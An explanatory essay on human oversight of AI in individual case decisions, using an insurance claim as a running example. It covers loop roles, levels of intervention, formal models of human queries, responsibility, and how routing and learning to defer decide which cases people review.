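# Human oversight of AI in individual case decisions: control, reviewer autonomy and efficiency

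## Case decisions, continuous control and the human in the loop

Human oversight of AI is the work people do to watch an AI system, notice when it goes wrong and step in. Much of this work concerns case decisions, each of which deals with a single matter that has its own file and outcome. For example, an insurer pays or refuses a claim, a bank grants or declines a loan, a judge sets bail, or a factory orders a repair. An AI system may decide a case alone, or it may make a recommendation that a person, the reviewer, checks and then accepts or corrects. The affected person is the one whose claim, loan or liberty is at stake.

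Suppose a patient who has had a knee operation sends her health insurer a €420 bill for her thirteenth to eighteenth sessions of physiotherapy. The insurer's AI system finds a limit of twelve sessions in her policy and recommends refusal. But the policy also allows further sessions on medical grounds, and the system has missed a scanned letter in the file in which the surgeon describes an infection after the operation. A reviewer who opens the letter can see within a minute or two that the insurer should pay, but one who looks only at the bill and the session limit will probably agree with the refusal, because it is correct on those facts alone.

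In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) separates case decisions, such as those on reimbursement claims, from continuous control. Continuous control means steering a process moment by moment, as in driving or flying, where each action changes the next situation. Much of the vocabulary of oversight comes from this kind of work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three sources: aviation, where a user must prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where a person must authorise a grave action; and machine learning, where people's responses help to train a model. None of these began with office casework, and their lessons apply to it only in part.

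### The driver and the clerk

Herrmann's main example of continuous control is parking. A driver who parks by hand judges the situation and corrects the steering or speed every 100 to 500 milliseconds. With automatic parking she only picks the space and starts the manoeuvre, but if something goes wrong, the situation on the street determines how long she has to react. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, cites reports that Tesla cars handed control back to their drivers seconds before impact, too late for an unprepared person to do much. A US Federal Aviation Administration design standard gives part of the explanation: users cannot stay aware of a system passively, and those with less to do may respond more slowly in an emergency. Where even an alert person would be too slow, engineers sometimes have the system take over from the human.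 Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, describe a system on the F-16 fighter that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. They report that it has saved 13 pilots since its introduction in 2014.

A decision on the knee claim can wait for review. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) focus on whether a person can act before an output takes effect, regardless of how many hours pass in between. An insurer that holds the day's refusals overnight and posts the letters only after a reviewer has gone through the batch can still stop any of them. The outputs that control a moving car cannot be held back in this way.

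Unlike the driver's, the clerk's shortage of time comes from the number of files and the number of staff, both of which the employer can change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a lender where a person reviews about 300 proposals a day from an AI system, including some to freeze accounts or send them to debt collection. Over eight hours without a break, that leaves 96 seconds for each.

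Feedback differs even more. The driver turns the wheel and sees the car turn. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that a true control loop carries information from sensors to a controller and instructions back to the machine, and that decision systems lack this return path. A reviewer who confirms the refusal of the knee claim just sees the next file. If the patient objects, word of the mistake may arrive months later, quite possibly in another department, and if she gives up, it never arrives. Mistakes in the claimant's favour are even less likely to be reported, since someone who receives money she was not owed has little reason to write in. Wilson and colleagues conclude that "loop" is a poor metaphor for decision systems. The phrase "human in the loop" is probably too well established to drop, but their observation about feedback holds for most offices that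 decide claims.

A driver can quickly correct a small steering error but cannot undo a crash. Wrong case decisions fall between the two. An insurer that wrongly refused a claim can reopen the file and pay, but a late payment will not repair the knee of a patient who stopped treatment because she could not afford it. Drivers correct small errors routinely as they watch the road, whereas a wrong refusal stands until somebody reopens the file.

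Cases are also less independent than they look. Herrmann notes that one customer may figure in several decisions at once, and that an order may have to wait for a court ruling on which other deliveries also depend. A shared AI system also links cases because the same faults recur across them. His example is a system that wrongly suspects people with dual citizenship of social fraud. A reviewer who clears one of them helps only that person and may never see enough other files to notice the pattern.

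A driver or pilot sits inside the machine and shares the danger with passengers and bystanders, so self-preservation is one motive for careful oversight. A reviewer loses nothing when the insurer wrongly refuses a claim, so the employer has to supply the motive. The loss falls on the affected person, whom, as Wilson and colleagues remark, people rarely describe as "in the loop".

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight in a way meant to cover both settings, and distinguish three ways it can reduce harm. Two of them match the driver's and the clerk's problems quite closely. The driver needs to manage what they call handover, which means taking over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, and this requires knowing at that moment what is going on. The clerk's task is error detection. She has the whole file and perhaps the time to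 read it, but no alarm marks the file that contains a mistake, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself, makes her less likely to find it. The third, synergy, also requires the reviewer to leave correct recommendations alone, ideally so that person and system together do better than either would separately.

### A pump that may be about to fail

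Predictive maintenance, in which software forecasts machine breakdowns, belongs to both categories. In Herrmann's example, sensors track the pressure in a pump, and the system issues an alert when fluctuations suggest a failure. The monitoring is continuous, but each alert is a case for the plant operator to decide. Before a repair order goes out, someone should check whether the pump is really likely to fail and whether the replacement is worth its cost. False alarms are common when a plant first introduces such a system, and acting on all of them would lead to many needless repairs.

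The operator can put a spare pump within reach, ignore the alert and see whether the old pump keeps running, a test that is hard to imagine with a claim. This is the simplest of several kinds of intervention that Herrmann distinguishes, and she learns from it how far to trust the next alert. But if she follows the alert and replaces the pump, she may never find out whether it would have failed. She also faces time pressure that the claims reviewer does not, because a faulty pump keeps deteriorating while its alert sits in the queue. If the system misclassifies a failing pump as healthy, no alert appears, so she has no case to review.

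### In, on and over the loop

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out the usual terms. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate results. With a reviewer in the loop, the refusal letter for the knee claim goes out only after the reviewer approves it. With a reviewer on the loop, it goes out at six o'clock unless the reviewer stops it. With a manager over the loop, no one reviews the individual claim. The manager has decided that the system may refuse claims above the session limit, and at the end of the month she reads how many it refused.

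Baum and Laux replace the picture of positions around a loop with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a gate, and therefore in the loop, if the claim stays undecided, and a switch, and therefore on the loop, if the refusal takes effect anyway. They divide work over the loop into setting limits in advance and reviewing results afterwards. Both affect how the system treats claims in general, but neither lets anyone stop this particular refusal. The same person can hold several of these roles at once. In their example of a self-driving car, the driver must confirm each lane change (a gate) and may override the route (a switch), but she can only adjust the sensitivity of emergency braking beforehand because it happens too fast for her to intervene.

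Engineering psychology offers an older and finer scale. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sought an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They distinguished four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can have its own level of automation. The insurer's system might read documents and count sessions on its own, suggest an outcome, and leave a clerk to send the letter. This division helps locate errors. The error in the knee claim arose when the system gathered and analysed the documents, but the office asks its reviewer only about the final choice.

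Two levels on their scale matter especially for case decisions. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. The scale treats this difference as one more increment, but Baum and Laux object that it is a change of kind, from gate to switch. They are surely right from the point of view of a patient whose claim the computer suggests refusing. If the reviewer is ill that day, the claim waits at level 5 but is refused at level 6 once the time for a veto runs out.

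In a 2020 paper available from the STS Roundtable, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues more broadly that a single ladder of levels can represent only situations in which more automation comes with less human control. Such a ladder cannot represent, for instance, software that finds the surgeon's letter and places it next to the recommendation, which adds automation and leaves the reviewer better able to decide.

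*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates control in the loop, where a person must approve each decision, as the strongest form and the slowest, but adds that it decays into rubber-stamping when volume is high. Control on the loop, where a person monitors the system and can intervene, keeps more of the speed but relies on vigilance, which fades. Control over the loop copes with any volume but discovers individual harm late. Hobbs and Li, writing about aerospace, recommend control in the loop for discrete actions with long intervals between decisions, and control on the loop where human decisions would come too slowly. By that advice, individual claims seem suited to control in the loop, but their high volume makes it less suitable. Baum and Laux argue that a person who clicks "approve" without judging is not overseeing anything, and that a well-prepared person who can intervene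 may do more good. Their argument is conceptual and not based on measurements, and the power to intervene is no better than careless approval if nobody has time to use it.

### Four aims in one claims office

Suppose the knee claim goes to a hypothetical office that receives 1,000 claims a day and employs ten reviewers. The AI system makes a recommendation on every claim. If a reviewer has to approve each recommendation, each reviewer handles 100 files a day, which leaves 4.8 minutes per file in an eight-hour day with no breaks.

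People want four things from such an office. Controllability is how far people can direct, change or stop what the AI system does. Reviewer autonomy is the reviewer's real freedom to depart from the recommendation on their own judgment. Meaningful oversight is human involvement that can change the outcome, by people with enough information, competence and authority to do so for good reasons. Efficiency is how much automation reduces working time and delay.

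Definitions of the third aim differ. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe meaningful human control as a unity of understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility, all of which concern what the person is in a position to do. The EDPS (2025), in a paper on human oversight of automated decision-making, calls oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Oversight can meet one definition without meeting the other. On a day when every recommendation is correct, an attentive reviewer changes nothing, yet she would have caught a wrong one, and Baum and Laux count that readiness as a large part of good oversight. But a reviewer who has every power and all the relevant information, and still misses most of the errors over a year, does little to protect anyone. A single file can show whether the reviewer had the means to decide well, but it takes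 many files to judge whether oversight improves results.

The office can easily achieve one of the four aims by giving up another. If it lets the system settle every claim under €500 alone, it saves a great deal of staff time, but nobody can stop the knee refusal before it reaches the patient. If the manager programs the system to refuse everything above the session limit and locks the result, management has very firm control over the system, but the reviewer who has read the surgeon's letter cannot act on it. Letting reviewers overturn anything without opening the file or giving a reason grants them plenty of autonomy, but a reviewer who pays a claim on a whim is not exercising meaningful oversight. If the ten reviewers instead read each file carefully, at 20 minutes a file, they would finish 240 claims a day and leave 760 in the queue.

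These conflicts do not always arise. Software that displays the surgeon's letter, for example, could help the reviewer decide both faster and better. Distrust does not always make decisions safer, either. Herrmann warns that users who permanently distrust an AI system check its work needlessly and can make the combined work of people and machine worse, just as users who trust it too much let serious errors through.

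A common answer is to focus human attention where the stakes are highest. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) asks for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people's rights is high and accepts lighter forms where it is lower. Liu and Xu would let AI decide low-risk routine matters alone, propose decisions under human supervision at moderate risk, and play only a supporting role at high risk. Applying this can be hard, because the office can sort claims by amount far more easily than by how much they matter to the claimant. Our €420 claim is minor for the insurer, but if the patient cannot pay for the sessions herself, it may determine how well she walks next year.

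## What a person can change in a case decision

Once the knee claim reaches a reviewer, how much she can help depends on what the software lets her change. If the screen offers only "confirm" and "stop", she can stop the refusal letter but cannot pay the patient. With other controls, she might approve the €420, correct the file and have the system decide again, or hold back all similar refusals until someone finds the fault. Herrmann calls each of these steps an intervention, meaning a temporary change to a decision, or to the data or rules behind it, after which the system resumes normal work. A system has intervenability if its interface supports the whole range of useful interventions.

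Schmidt and Herrmann (2017), in *Intervention User Interfaces*, introduced the idea of intervention for automated processes such as driving, heating and lighting. They argued that staying alert is difficult, and that constant watching is pointless while a system does what its users want. They therefore thought users should step in only in exceptional cases, but be able to do so quickly and with immediate effect. One of their examples is a lamp with a motion sensor. The owner sets its timing once, and on a rare evening keeps the light on longer or turns it off early. They also expected interventions to make design easier, since developers need not foresee every exception if users can handle the unusual ones.

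A year later Herrmann, Schmidt and Degeling, in *From Interaction to Intervention*, extended the idea to work that people and software do together. An intervention can then address a colleague as well as an algorithm, for instance when a reviewer asks the payments clerk to hold a transfer. They also warned that people may make mistakes under stress because they rarely intervene and cannot realistically practise it. As one remedy, they suggested requiring two people to start an intervention in a truck's automatic braking but letting either end it alone. An insurer could apply the same rule to suspending a whole class of refusals.

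The term "intervenability" was applied to case decisions last, in Herrmann's 2025 Springer chapter. Data-protection law already used it for individuals' rights to withdraw consent, object to an automated result or have their data deleted. The person who intervenes is the patient in that legal sense, but usually the reviewer in Herrmann's chapter.

### Six levels of intervention

Herrmann distinguishes six levels. The examples below transfer them to the claims office.

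| Level | What the reviewer does | In the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects the recommendation and lets the system decide later, when new information arrives or a deadline passes | The surgeon's letter is barely legible, so she holds the claim until the clinic sends a better copy, or for two weeks at most |
| 2 | Rejects or modifies this one decision | She has read the letter and approves the €420 herself |
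| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for this case | She records the infection as a medical ground, and the system decides again |
| 4 | Varies the settings to see what happens | She runs the claim with the scanned letter and then with its text typed in, to find out whether the scan is the problem |
| 5 | Changes settings or rules for a type of future case | She has the system hold all refusals of physiotherapy after knee surgery until technicians have repaired the scanner |
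| 6 | Acts on several linked cases and allows for side effects | She holds the physiotherapy claim together with a claim for a knee brace, because both draw on the same yearly allowance |

He orders the levels by mental effort, which he equates with how much planning an intervention takes. He bases this on action regulation theory, a psychological account of work that separates choosing a goal, orienting oneself, planning, monitoring and learning from feedback. At level 1, the reviewer has to plan only when the system should take up the claim again. At level 2, she can often rely on habit, because she has already approved hundreds of physiotherapy bills. Level 3 takes more foresight, because she influences the outcome indirectly and has to anticipate how the system will treat the new entry. If she mistakenly dates the infection before the operation, the system may well refuse the claim again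 for a different reason.

At level 4, a person cannot predict the result of a change and has to learn from it. In Herrmann's fuller version of the pump example, the plant operator can do more than ignore the alert. She raises the pressure threshold that triggers alerts, then checks old cases in which the warnings were right to see whether the system would still have given them. A claims reviewer could do the same with last month's files, which would be much better than experimenting on a live claim while the patient waits.

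At level 5, feedback comes even later. A reviewer who holds back knee refusals today has to imagine claims that patients have not yet sent in, including some that the insurer should refuse. At level 6, a decision can also have side effects on other claims. Suppose the patient has €700 left in her yearly allowance for therapy and medical aids, and a €380 claim for the brace is also waiting. If the reviewer pays €420 for the physiotherapy, the remaining €280 is €100 too little to cover the brace.

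### Stops, workarounds and lasting changes

An off switch is a poor substitute for an intervention. Emergency braking systems in trucks, for example, prevent rear-end collisions but also brake when a car merges closely in front. Some drivers therefore switch the system off, and some of them forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the system for a preset time, after which the system restarts and signals that it is on again. In the claims office, hardly anyone would shut down the AI system over one doubtful refusal, because that would halt work on the day's other 999 claims, whereas holding the one claim would barely disrupt the work.

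People who can neither stop nor adjust a system often find a way around it. A clerk might enter sessions thirteen to eighteen as a new course of treatment, so that the limit of twelve no longer applies. The patient gets her money, but the file now contains a false entry and nobody learns that the system overlooks scanned letters. Herrmann and colleagues define workarounds broadly, as anything people knowingly do against the routines, the rules or the restrictions of the software. Some workarounds are sensible and others are illegal. An intervention may produce the same payment, but it uses an option that the designers and the employer have provided, so others can see and check it.

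A reconfiguration changes the system for all later cases, for example by retraining it or altering a rule. Herrmann uses an office coffee machine to explain how this differs from an intervention. Someone who turns a knob to get more water in one cup has intervened, and the next person still gets the usual coffee. If the knob changes the standard setting, everyone afterwards gets weaker coffee, perhaps without knowing why. Herrmann and colleagues therefore want lasting changes to be either negotiated among the affected users or approved by someone with the authority to do so. Frequent interventions of the same kind suggest that the system needs to be reconfigured.

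This boundary is less clear for case decisions than for coffee. When the reviewer pays the knee claim at level 2, the payment is permanent and the system never changed, so there is nothing to resume. The time limit matters most at level 5, but the definition of that level includes it only for continuous control, not for case decisions. The accompanying example does have an end, since the user delays certain orders until a supplier has updated its warranties. A new rule for future knee claims that has no end is a reconfiguration that nobody has approved. An office that lets reviewers work at this level should set the software to require an expiry date for each new rule.

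### What the interface must provide

A reviewer needs grounds for intervening, and she learns very little from "Session limit exceeded." In a parking example, Herrmann describes a car about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree and asks whether its camera is dirty or its software doesn't account for such soil. The knee claim raises a similar question. If the system failed to read the surgeon's letter, the reviewer can probably solve the problem by typing in the text, but if it read the letter and gave the infection too little weight, she will have to change the decision herself. The interface should therefore show which documents the system used and what information it took from them. Schmidt and Herrmann also ask for previews or simulations, so that users can see what an intervention would do before they commit to it.

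Everyone concerned must be able to see when an intervention starts and ends. In *Intervention and EUD*, a study of automated homes, Herrmann, Lentzsch and Degeling (2019) describe a fall detector in an elderly person's floor. The family turns it off while the grandchildren play on the carpet, and if nobody turns it back on, a later fall may go unnoticed. They conclude that any safety-related intervention needs a condition for resuming, such as a timer or the moment when the person is alone again. A claim on hold likewise needs an end date, because a pause that nobody ends affects the patient much as a refusal would. In another example, a teenager keeps the blinds down until two in the afternoon, and nobody else wakes up on time because the setting covers the whole house. A reviewer who holds back all knee refusals also changes the work of her nine colleagues, who need to know about it and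 may want a say.

Undoing an intervention should be easy, because interventions can go wrong and people explore more freely when they can go back. Schmidt and Herrmann point out that people may be able to reverse an action's impact even when they cannot reverse the action itself. The insurer can cancel a letter or payment at no cost before sending it. Afterwards it must write a second letter or ask for its money back. Holding the day's decisions overnight would therefore protect the patient from the reviewer's mistakes as well as the system's.

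Finally, Herrmann wants employees to record why they intervened, so that they and others can later judge whether the intervention was right and whether the system needs adjustment. A technician could use a note such as "Paid; system did not read the surgeon's letter", but not a bare override code. The controls should also be quick to reach, like an emergency button, and reviewers need to know that their managers will support them when they use the controls.

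All these requirements come from general principles of interface design, chiefly Ben Shneiderman's "golden rules", and Herrmann says that no empirical study has yet derived requirements specifically for interventions. Schmidt and Herrmann's 2017 principle that a system should demand as little attention as possible also works poorly for claims. It makes sense for a heating system, because the owner will notice if the room is cold. The reviewer of the knee claim has no such signal and will find the letter only if she pays attention to the file.

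### Weak points in the scheme

Herrmann derived the six levels by analysis and did not test them on users. He knows of no complete intervention interface, only single features such as the party button that keeps a heating system running late for one night. He expects laboratory studies to be difficult because interventions respond to rare problems that nobody can anticipate or reproduce on demand. This seems too pessimistic for case decisions, though it may be true of driving. An experimenter could mix files like the knee claim with ordinary ones, give one group of reviewers only "confirm" and "reject" and another group the first four levels, and compare outcomes and time taken. Without such a study, it is unknown whether the extra levels help reviewers or mainly give them more ways to make mistakes.

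The ranking by effort also omits much of the work. The chapter treats setting a goal and getting oriented as steps before the intervention, so they do not count towards its level. But a claims reviewer spends most of her time on these steps. She takes a minute or two to find the surgeon's letter and a few seconds to approve the payment. The ranking can also put the actions themselves in the wrong order, since ticking a box for medical grounds (level 3) is easier than working out a partial payment by hand (level 2).

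Some of the examples do not fit their levels either. Changing data for the current case belongs to level 3 by definition, yet the level 2 example is a user who enters data about an emergency into a warehouse system. The level 3 example is a rule that certain goods no longer get priority delivery, which sounds like a rule for a type of future case and so like level 5.

The overlap is a problem because level 3 also combines two very different acts. Recording the infection corrects a fact, and the insurer then applies the same rule to this patient as to everyone else. Raising the session limit from twelve to eighteen for her alone changes the rule, and the next patient with the same policy and history will still face a limit of twelve. A clerk may have no authority to raise the limit, since it is part of a contract. Herrmann says that managers must decide who may start which intervention and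 under what conditions, and that laws or contracts may rule some out. But his levels rank interventions by effort, so managers cannot use them to decide who may make which change. It would be better to let any reviewer correct a fact when the file contains evidence for the correction, and to allow only people with the necessary authority to change a rule. The knee claim needs no rule change, because the policy already allows further sessions on medical grounds.

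### The reviewer as an oracle

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a machine can solve. It models a program and a person together as an "oracle machine", a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source (the oracle) and continue with the answer. Here the oracle is the human reviewer, who may be tired, inconsistent or wrong. The model requires only that the programmer could not work out the reviewer's answer in advance.

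Only some questions count as a "real query". Different answers must be able to send the program down different paths, and those paths must not all lead to the same set of possible outcomes. A request for a reason code is not a real query if the software refuses the claim whichever code the reviewer picks. The power to halt the program is not a real query either. This gives three arrangements, in which x is the claim and f(q) is the reviewer's answer to a question q.

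- In trivial monitoring, the program computes an outcome g(x) without her, and she can only let it through or stop it.
- In endpoint action, the program prepares a question h(x) and her answer f(h(x)) is the outcome. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
- In involved interaction, the program computes a first question q₁ from x, uses the answer f(q₁) to work out a second question q₂, and so on, possibly with no fixed limit. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

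Their example is a route planner. It can offer a driver one route to accept or reject, or several to choose from. It can also start from her goal, such as "I want to visit my sibling", ask when she is travelling and what she needs to bring, and then suggest the train.

The model distinguishes arrangements that look the same on screen by what the reviewer's answer can do. Baum and Laux's distinction between a gate and a switch depends instead on what happens if she does nothing. A reviewer who must confirm every refusal but cannot replace it with a payment acts as a gate in their terms, but is only a trivial monitor in the model. If rejecting a refusal automatically leads to payment, her rejection is an endpoint action.

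Herrmann's levels only partly fit this model. Level 2 is an endpoint action, and repeated trials at level 4 resemble involved interaction. Level 3 falls in between, because the reviewer supplies one missing fact and the system then computes the outcome. Chiodo and colleagues mention such a single round of "ping-pong" but set intermediate forms aside to study the two extremes. This is unfortunate for an office that decides claims, since correcting a fact and letting the system recalculate is probably one of the most useful things a reviewer can do. Levels 5 and 6 lie outside the model, which covers one decision at a time.

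The two accounts also give nearly opposite advice. Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction where possible, because more real queries give people more influence and more chances to catch a fault. Herrmann wants interventions to remain exceptional and would replace or reconfigure a system that needed them routinely. They differ partly because Chiodo and colleagues' formal account aims to prevent harm and does not try to optimise average performance. In an office with 4.8 minutes per file, six questions at 30 seconds each would leave the reviewer 1.8 minutes to read the documents.

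Chiodo and colleagues expect passive monitors to suffer from automation bias, fatigue and a lack of courage to halt the process, while an endpoint action depends on a single judgment with no backup. Longer interactions with more questions can also tire people, blur their roles and make a large number of clicks look like influence. Answering twenty fixed yes-or-no questions is mathematically almost the same as choosing once from a list of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, but a person could only manage the questions. It is also hard to verify which arrangement an office has, because software may ask a sensible question and then ignore the answer. An inspector would have to analyse the program itself.

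### Explanation against responsibility

Chiodo and colleagues also claim that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explainability and clear responsibility. Each real query reveals something about what the program is doing at that point, so a series of them breaks one large black box into several small ones. But the longer the series, the harder it is to tell which answer or computation caused a bad outcome. Suppose the system asks the reviewer four questions about the knee claim and then wrongly refuses it. The record shows the questions and her answers, but perhaps not how much each answer counted. If she had merely approved a finished refusal, it would be clear that she had approved it, but not how the system had reached it.

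Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that knowing who approved a decision does not settle who should answer for it. They discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The software gave the human operator, who had been looking down, her first warning 0.2 seconds before impact. She was held liable, despite allegations that the technology was flawed and the company's safety culture poor. When a process ends with a single human action, it is easy to blame the person who took it, sometimes wrongly.

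A simple arrangement also does not always make liability clear. *Explainability matters* (2025), an analysis of liability in healthcare, considers an endpoint action with a very opaque system, in which a doctor receives a diagnosis without reasons and decides whether to follow it. A doctor who follows the system is not liable if it is right, and may share the liability with the manufacturer or even pass all of it on if it is wrong. The doctor therefore has an incentive to agree with the system even when its accuracy is low. This argument is about incentives and does not report how doctors behave, but it weakens the claim that opacity at least makes responsibility clear.

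Other work questions the opposite half of the trade-off, the claim that a long chain of steps must obscure responsibility. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier and colleagues, 2025) treats explainability as part of accountability and describes ways to divide responsibility numerically. One method assigns a step responsibility of 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest cause that contains it, so a step whose smallest cause has three members scores one third. Another uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each participant adds over all the orders in which the participants could join. These methods need a formal model of the process as a set of states and transitions, which an insurer with a machine-learning system and ten reviewers is unlikely to have. They also measure only causal responsibility, which a court may or may not translate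 into a share of the damages.

"Unavoidable" therefore seems too strong, at least for short interactions. If the insurer has kept the version of the system that refused the knee claim, a technician can run the file again with one answer changed and see whether the system still refuses it. This works well when the questions are the same every time. In a more involved interaction, a different first answer leads to different later questions. The reviewer never answered those questions, so the technician can only guess what she would have said.

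## Which cases reach a person, and what review costs

These controls help the patient only if her claim reaches a reviewer. Routing is the rule that determines which cases a person sees and which the system settles alone. With 1,000 claims a day and ten reviewers, our office can review every claim briefly or some of them properly.

### Four ways to choose cases

If the office reviews every claim, a person has a chance to catch every error. But reviewers get only a few minutes for each claim, and people notice fewer errors when they are rushed.

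Alternatively, reviewers see only the claims that the system flags, and no person reads the rest before the decisions go out. The flag may come from a fixed rule, such as an amount above €5,000, or from the system's estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Gaube and colleagues describe a division of labour in which an operator monitors individual outputs and a domain expert reviews borderline cases. If the flags are accurate, reviewers spend their time on the claims where errors are most likely.

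A random sample gives every claim the same chance of review, regardless of the system's confidence. It corrects few errors, since reviewers who check 5% of claims will come across only about 5% of the mistakes. It is more useful for measurement, because an office that reviews only flagged claims cannot know how often the system errs on the rest.

The office can also wait until someone asks for a review, which takes little staff time but helps only patients who realise something went wrong and have the energy to object. It could combine approaches by reviewing flagged claims and a small sample of the rest, and reopening any file on request.

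### When the system should hand a case over

In selective prediction, a system decides only the cases where its confidence is fairly high and passes the rest to someone else. The basic rule comes from C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a paper on machines that sort patterns into categories. For each case, the machine estimates the probability of each category and chooses the most probable one if its probability is high enough. Otherwise it makes no decision.

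The costs determine how confident the system must be to decide without review. Suppose a wrong decision costs €200, a review costs €10 and a correct automatic decision costs nothing. If the system estimates a 97% chance that its recommendation is right, deciding alone has an expected cost of 3% of €200, or €6, which is less than the €10 review. At 92%, the expected cost is €16, so a person should review the case. The dividing line is a 5% chance of error, which is €10 divided by €200. Chow proved that no other rule makes fewer errors for the same number of cases handed over.

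The proof assumes that the probabilities are right. A system that reports 97% confidence in claims it gets right only 90% of the time will decide many claims that it should send to a reviewer. Chow's rule also assigns the same penalty to every review, however accurate the reviewer is. But the reviewer may also be wrong, possibly on the same claims as the system.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel addressed this second problem in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), which introduced learning to defer. During training, the system learns both how to decide cases and when to leave them to a particular person, and the penalty for handing over a case depends on how that person does on it. In an invented example, one claim rests on a barely legible handwritten bill, and the system has a 70% chance of deciding it correctly while the reviewer has a 65% chance. Another claim includes a scanned letter, and the chances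 are 90% for the system and 99% for the reviewer. Chow's rule would hand over the claim with the handwritten bill first, although the reviewer would do slightly worse than the system. Learning to defer would hand over the claim with the scanned letter, where review raises the chance of a correct decision by nine percentage points. Madras and colleagues tested the method on data about criminal reoffending and patients' health, with simulated human decision makers. They found that it could make the joint decisions both more accurate and fairer, even when the simulated person was biased.

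Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turned the choice of which cases to send to a person into an ordinary classification problem. The model can output "defer" as well as "pay" or "refuse", and training rewards "defer" in cases where the expert was right. They proved that with enough data and a flexible enough model, this training arrives at the best possible rule, which is to defer whenever the expert is more likely to be right than the model. The method requires a record of the expert's decision in each training case. A claims office has such records only for claims that its reviewers saw, and the reviewers saw the recommendation before deciding, so the records may be a poor guide to how well they would decide other claims.

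In their basic form, neither of these methods limits how many cases go to people. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) adds a cap. The best policy then hands over the cases where having a person decide instead of the model would reduce the expected loss most, until the cap is reached. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves and colleagues, 2024) distributes cases among several people with different skills and separate workload limits. In fraud-detection experiments with teams of nine analysts, this lowered the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4% compared with simpler methods. The analysts were simulated, so the gain with real staff is not yet known.

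A cap also makes the review of one patient's claim depend on other people's claims. A reviewer may read a claim with a 6% chance of error on a quiet day, but the same claim may go out unread on a day with 1,500 claims. A manager who finds this unacceptable needs a fixed threshold and enough staff for busy days.

### Errors the system is sure of

Any rule that relies on the system's own confidence to choose cases for human review will leave out confident errors, and the knee claim is probably one of them. The system missed the surgeon's letter, which makes the refusal wrong and would have made the system unsure. Nothing it had read gave any reason for doubt, so it would rate the refusal as nearly certain.

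Better reviewers cannot correct errors they never see. The manager may not notice these errors either, because reviewers are busy correcting mistakes in the flagged claims, which makes the routing seem to work. Confident errors can also fall heavily on particular people. If the software cannot read one clinic's letters, it may repeatedly and wrongly refuse that clinic's patients without flagging any of their claims.

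Learning to defer could reduce the problem if the training data contained enough claims with scanned letters and a reviewer's decision on each. The model might then learn that people do better on such claims, even when it assigns a high probability to its own prediction. A simpler remedy would be a fixed rule that sends a reviewer every recommended refusal with an attachment from which the system extracted no text. Both remedies require someone to know about the weakness already, but reviewing a random sample of cases can reveal weaknesses that nobody suspected.

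### The claims office in numbers

An example with invented figures shows how much routing can matter. The AI system recommends the wrong outcome in 50 (5%) of the day's 1,000 claims. After breaks, meetings and letters, the ten reviewers each have six hours for review, or 3,600 minutes in all. They correct 40% of wrong recommendations (the detection rate) if they spend 3.6 minutes on a claim, and 80% if they spend ten. In either case, they wrongly overturn 2% of correct recommendations (the false override rate).

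If the ten reviewers spend a full day checking all the claims, at 3.6 minutes each, they correct 20 of the 50 errors but also overturn 19 of the 950 correct recommendations. That leaves 30 old errors and 19 new ones, a total of 49 wrong decisions, which is one fewer than without review.

At ten minutes per claim, the reviewers can check 360 claims. If the office picks these at random, they contain 18 errors on average. The reviewers correct about 14 of them but also change about seven correct decisions to wrong ones. If the office instead uses the system's flags to pick the 360 claims, and these contain 35 of the 50 errors, the reviewers correct 28 errors and introduce 6.5 new ones on average.

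| Arrangement | Minutes of review | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| All 1,000 claims, 3.6 minutes each | 3,600 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| 360 random claims, 10 minutes each | 3,600 | 14.4 | 6.8 | 42.4 |
| 360 flagged claims, 10 minutes each | 3,600 | 28 | 6.5 | 28.5 |
| All 1,000 claims, 10 minutes each | 10,000 | 40 | 19 | 29 |

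The option in the last row would need almost 28 reviewers and still leave slightly more wrong decisions than reviewing only the 360 flagged claims. The 640 unflagged claims contain 15 errors. Thorough review would correct 12 of these but make 12.5 of the 625 correct decisions wrong. If all mistakes count equally, the office does better not to review the unflagged claims.

The good result for flagged claims depends on two assumptions that may well be wrong. Claims that are hard for the system may be hard for people too, and if detection among them falls to 60%, the office ends up with 35.5 wrong decisions. A flag may also make reviewers suspicious of correct recommendations. If it raises the false override rate from 2% to 8%, they overturn 26 correct decisions, and 48 wrong ones remain.

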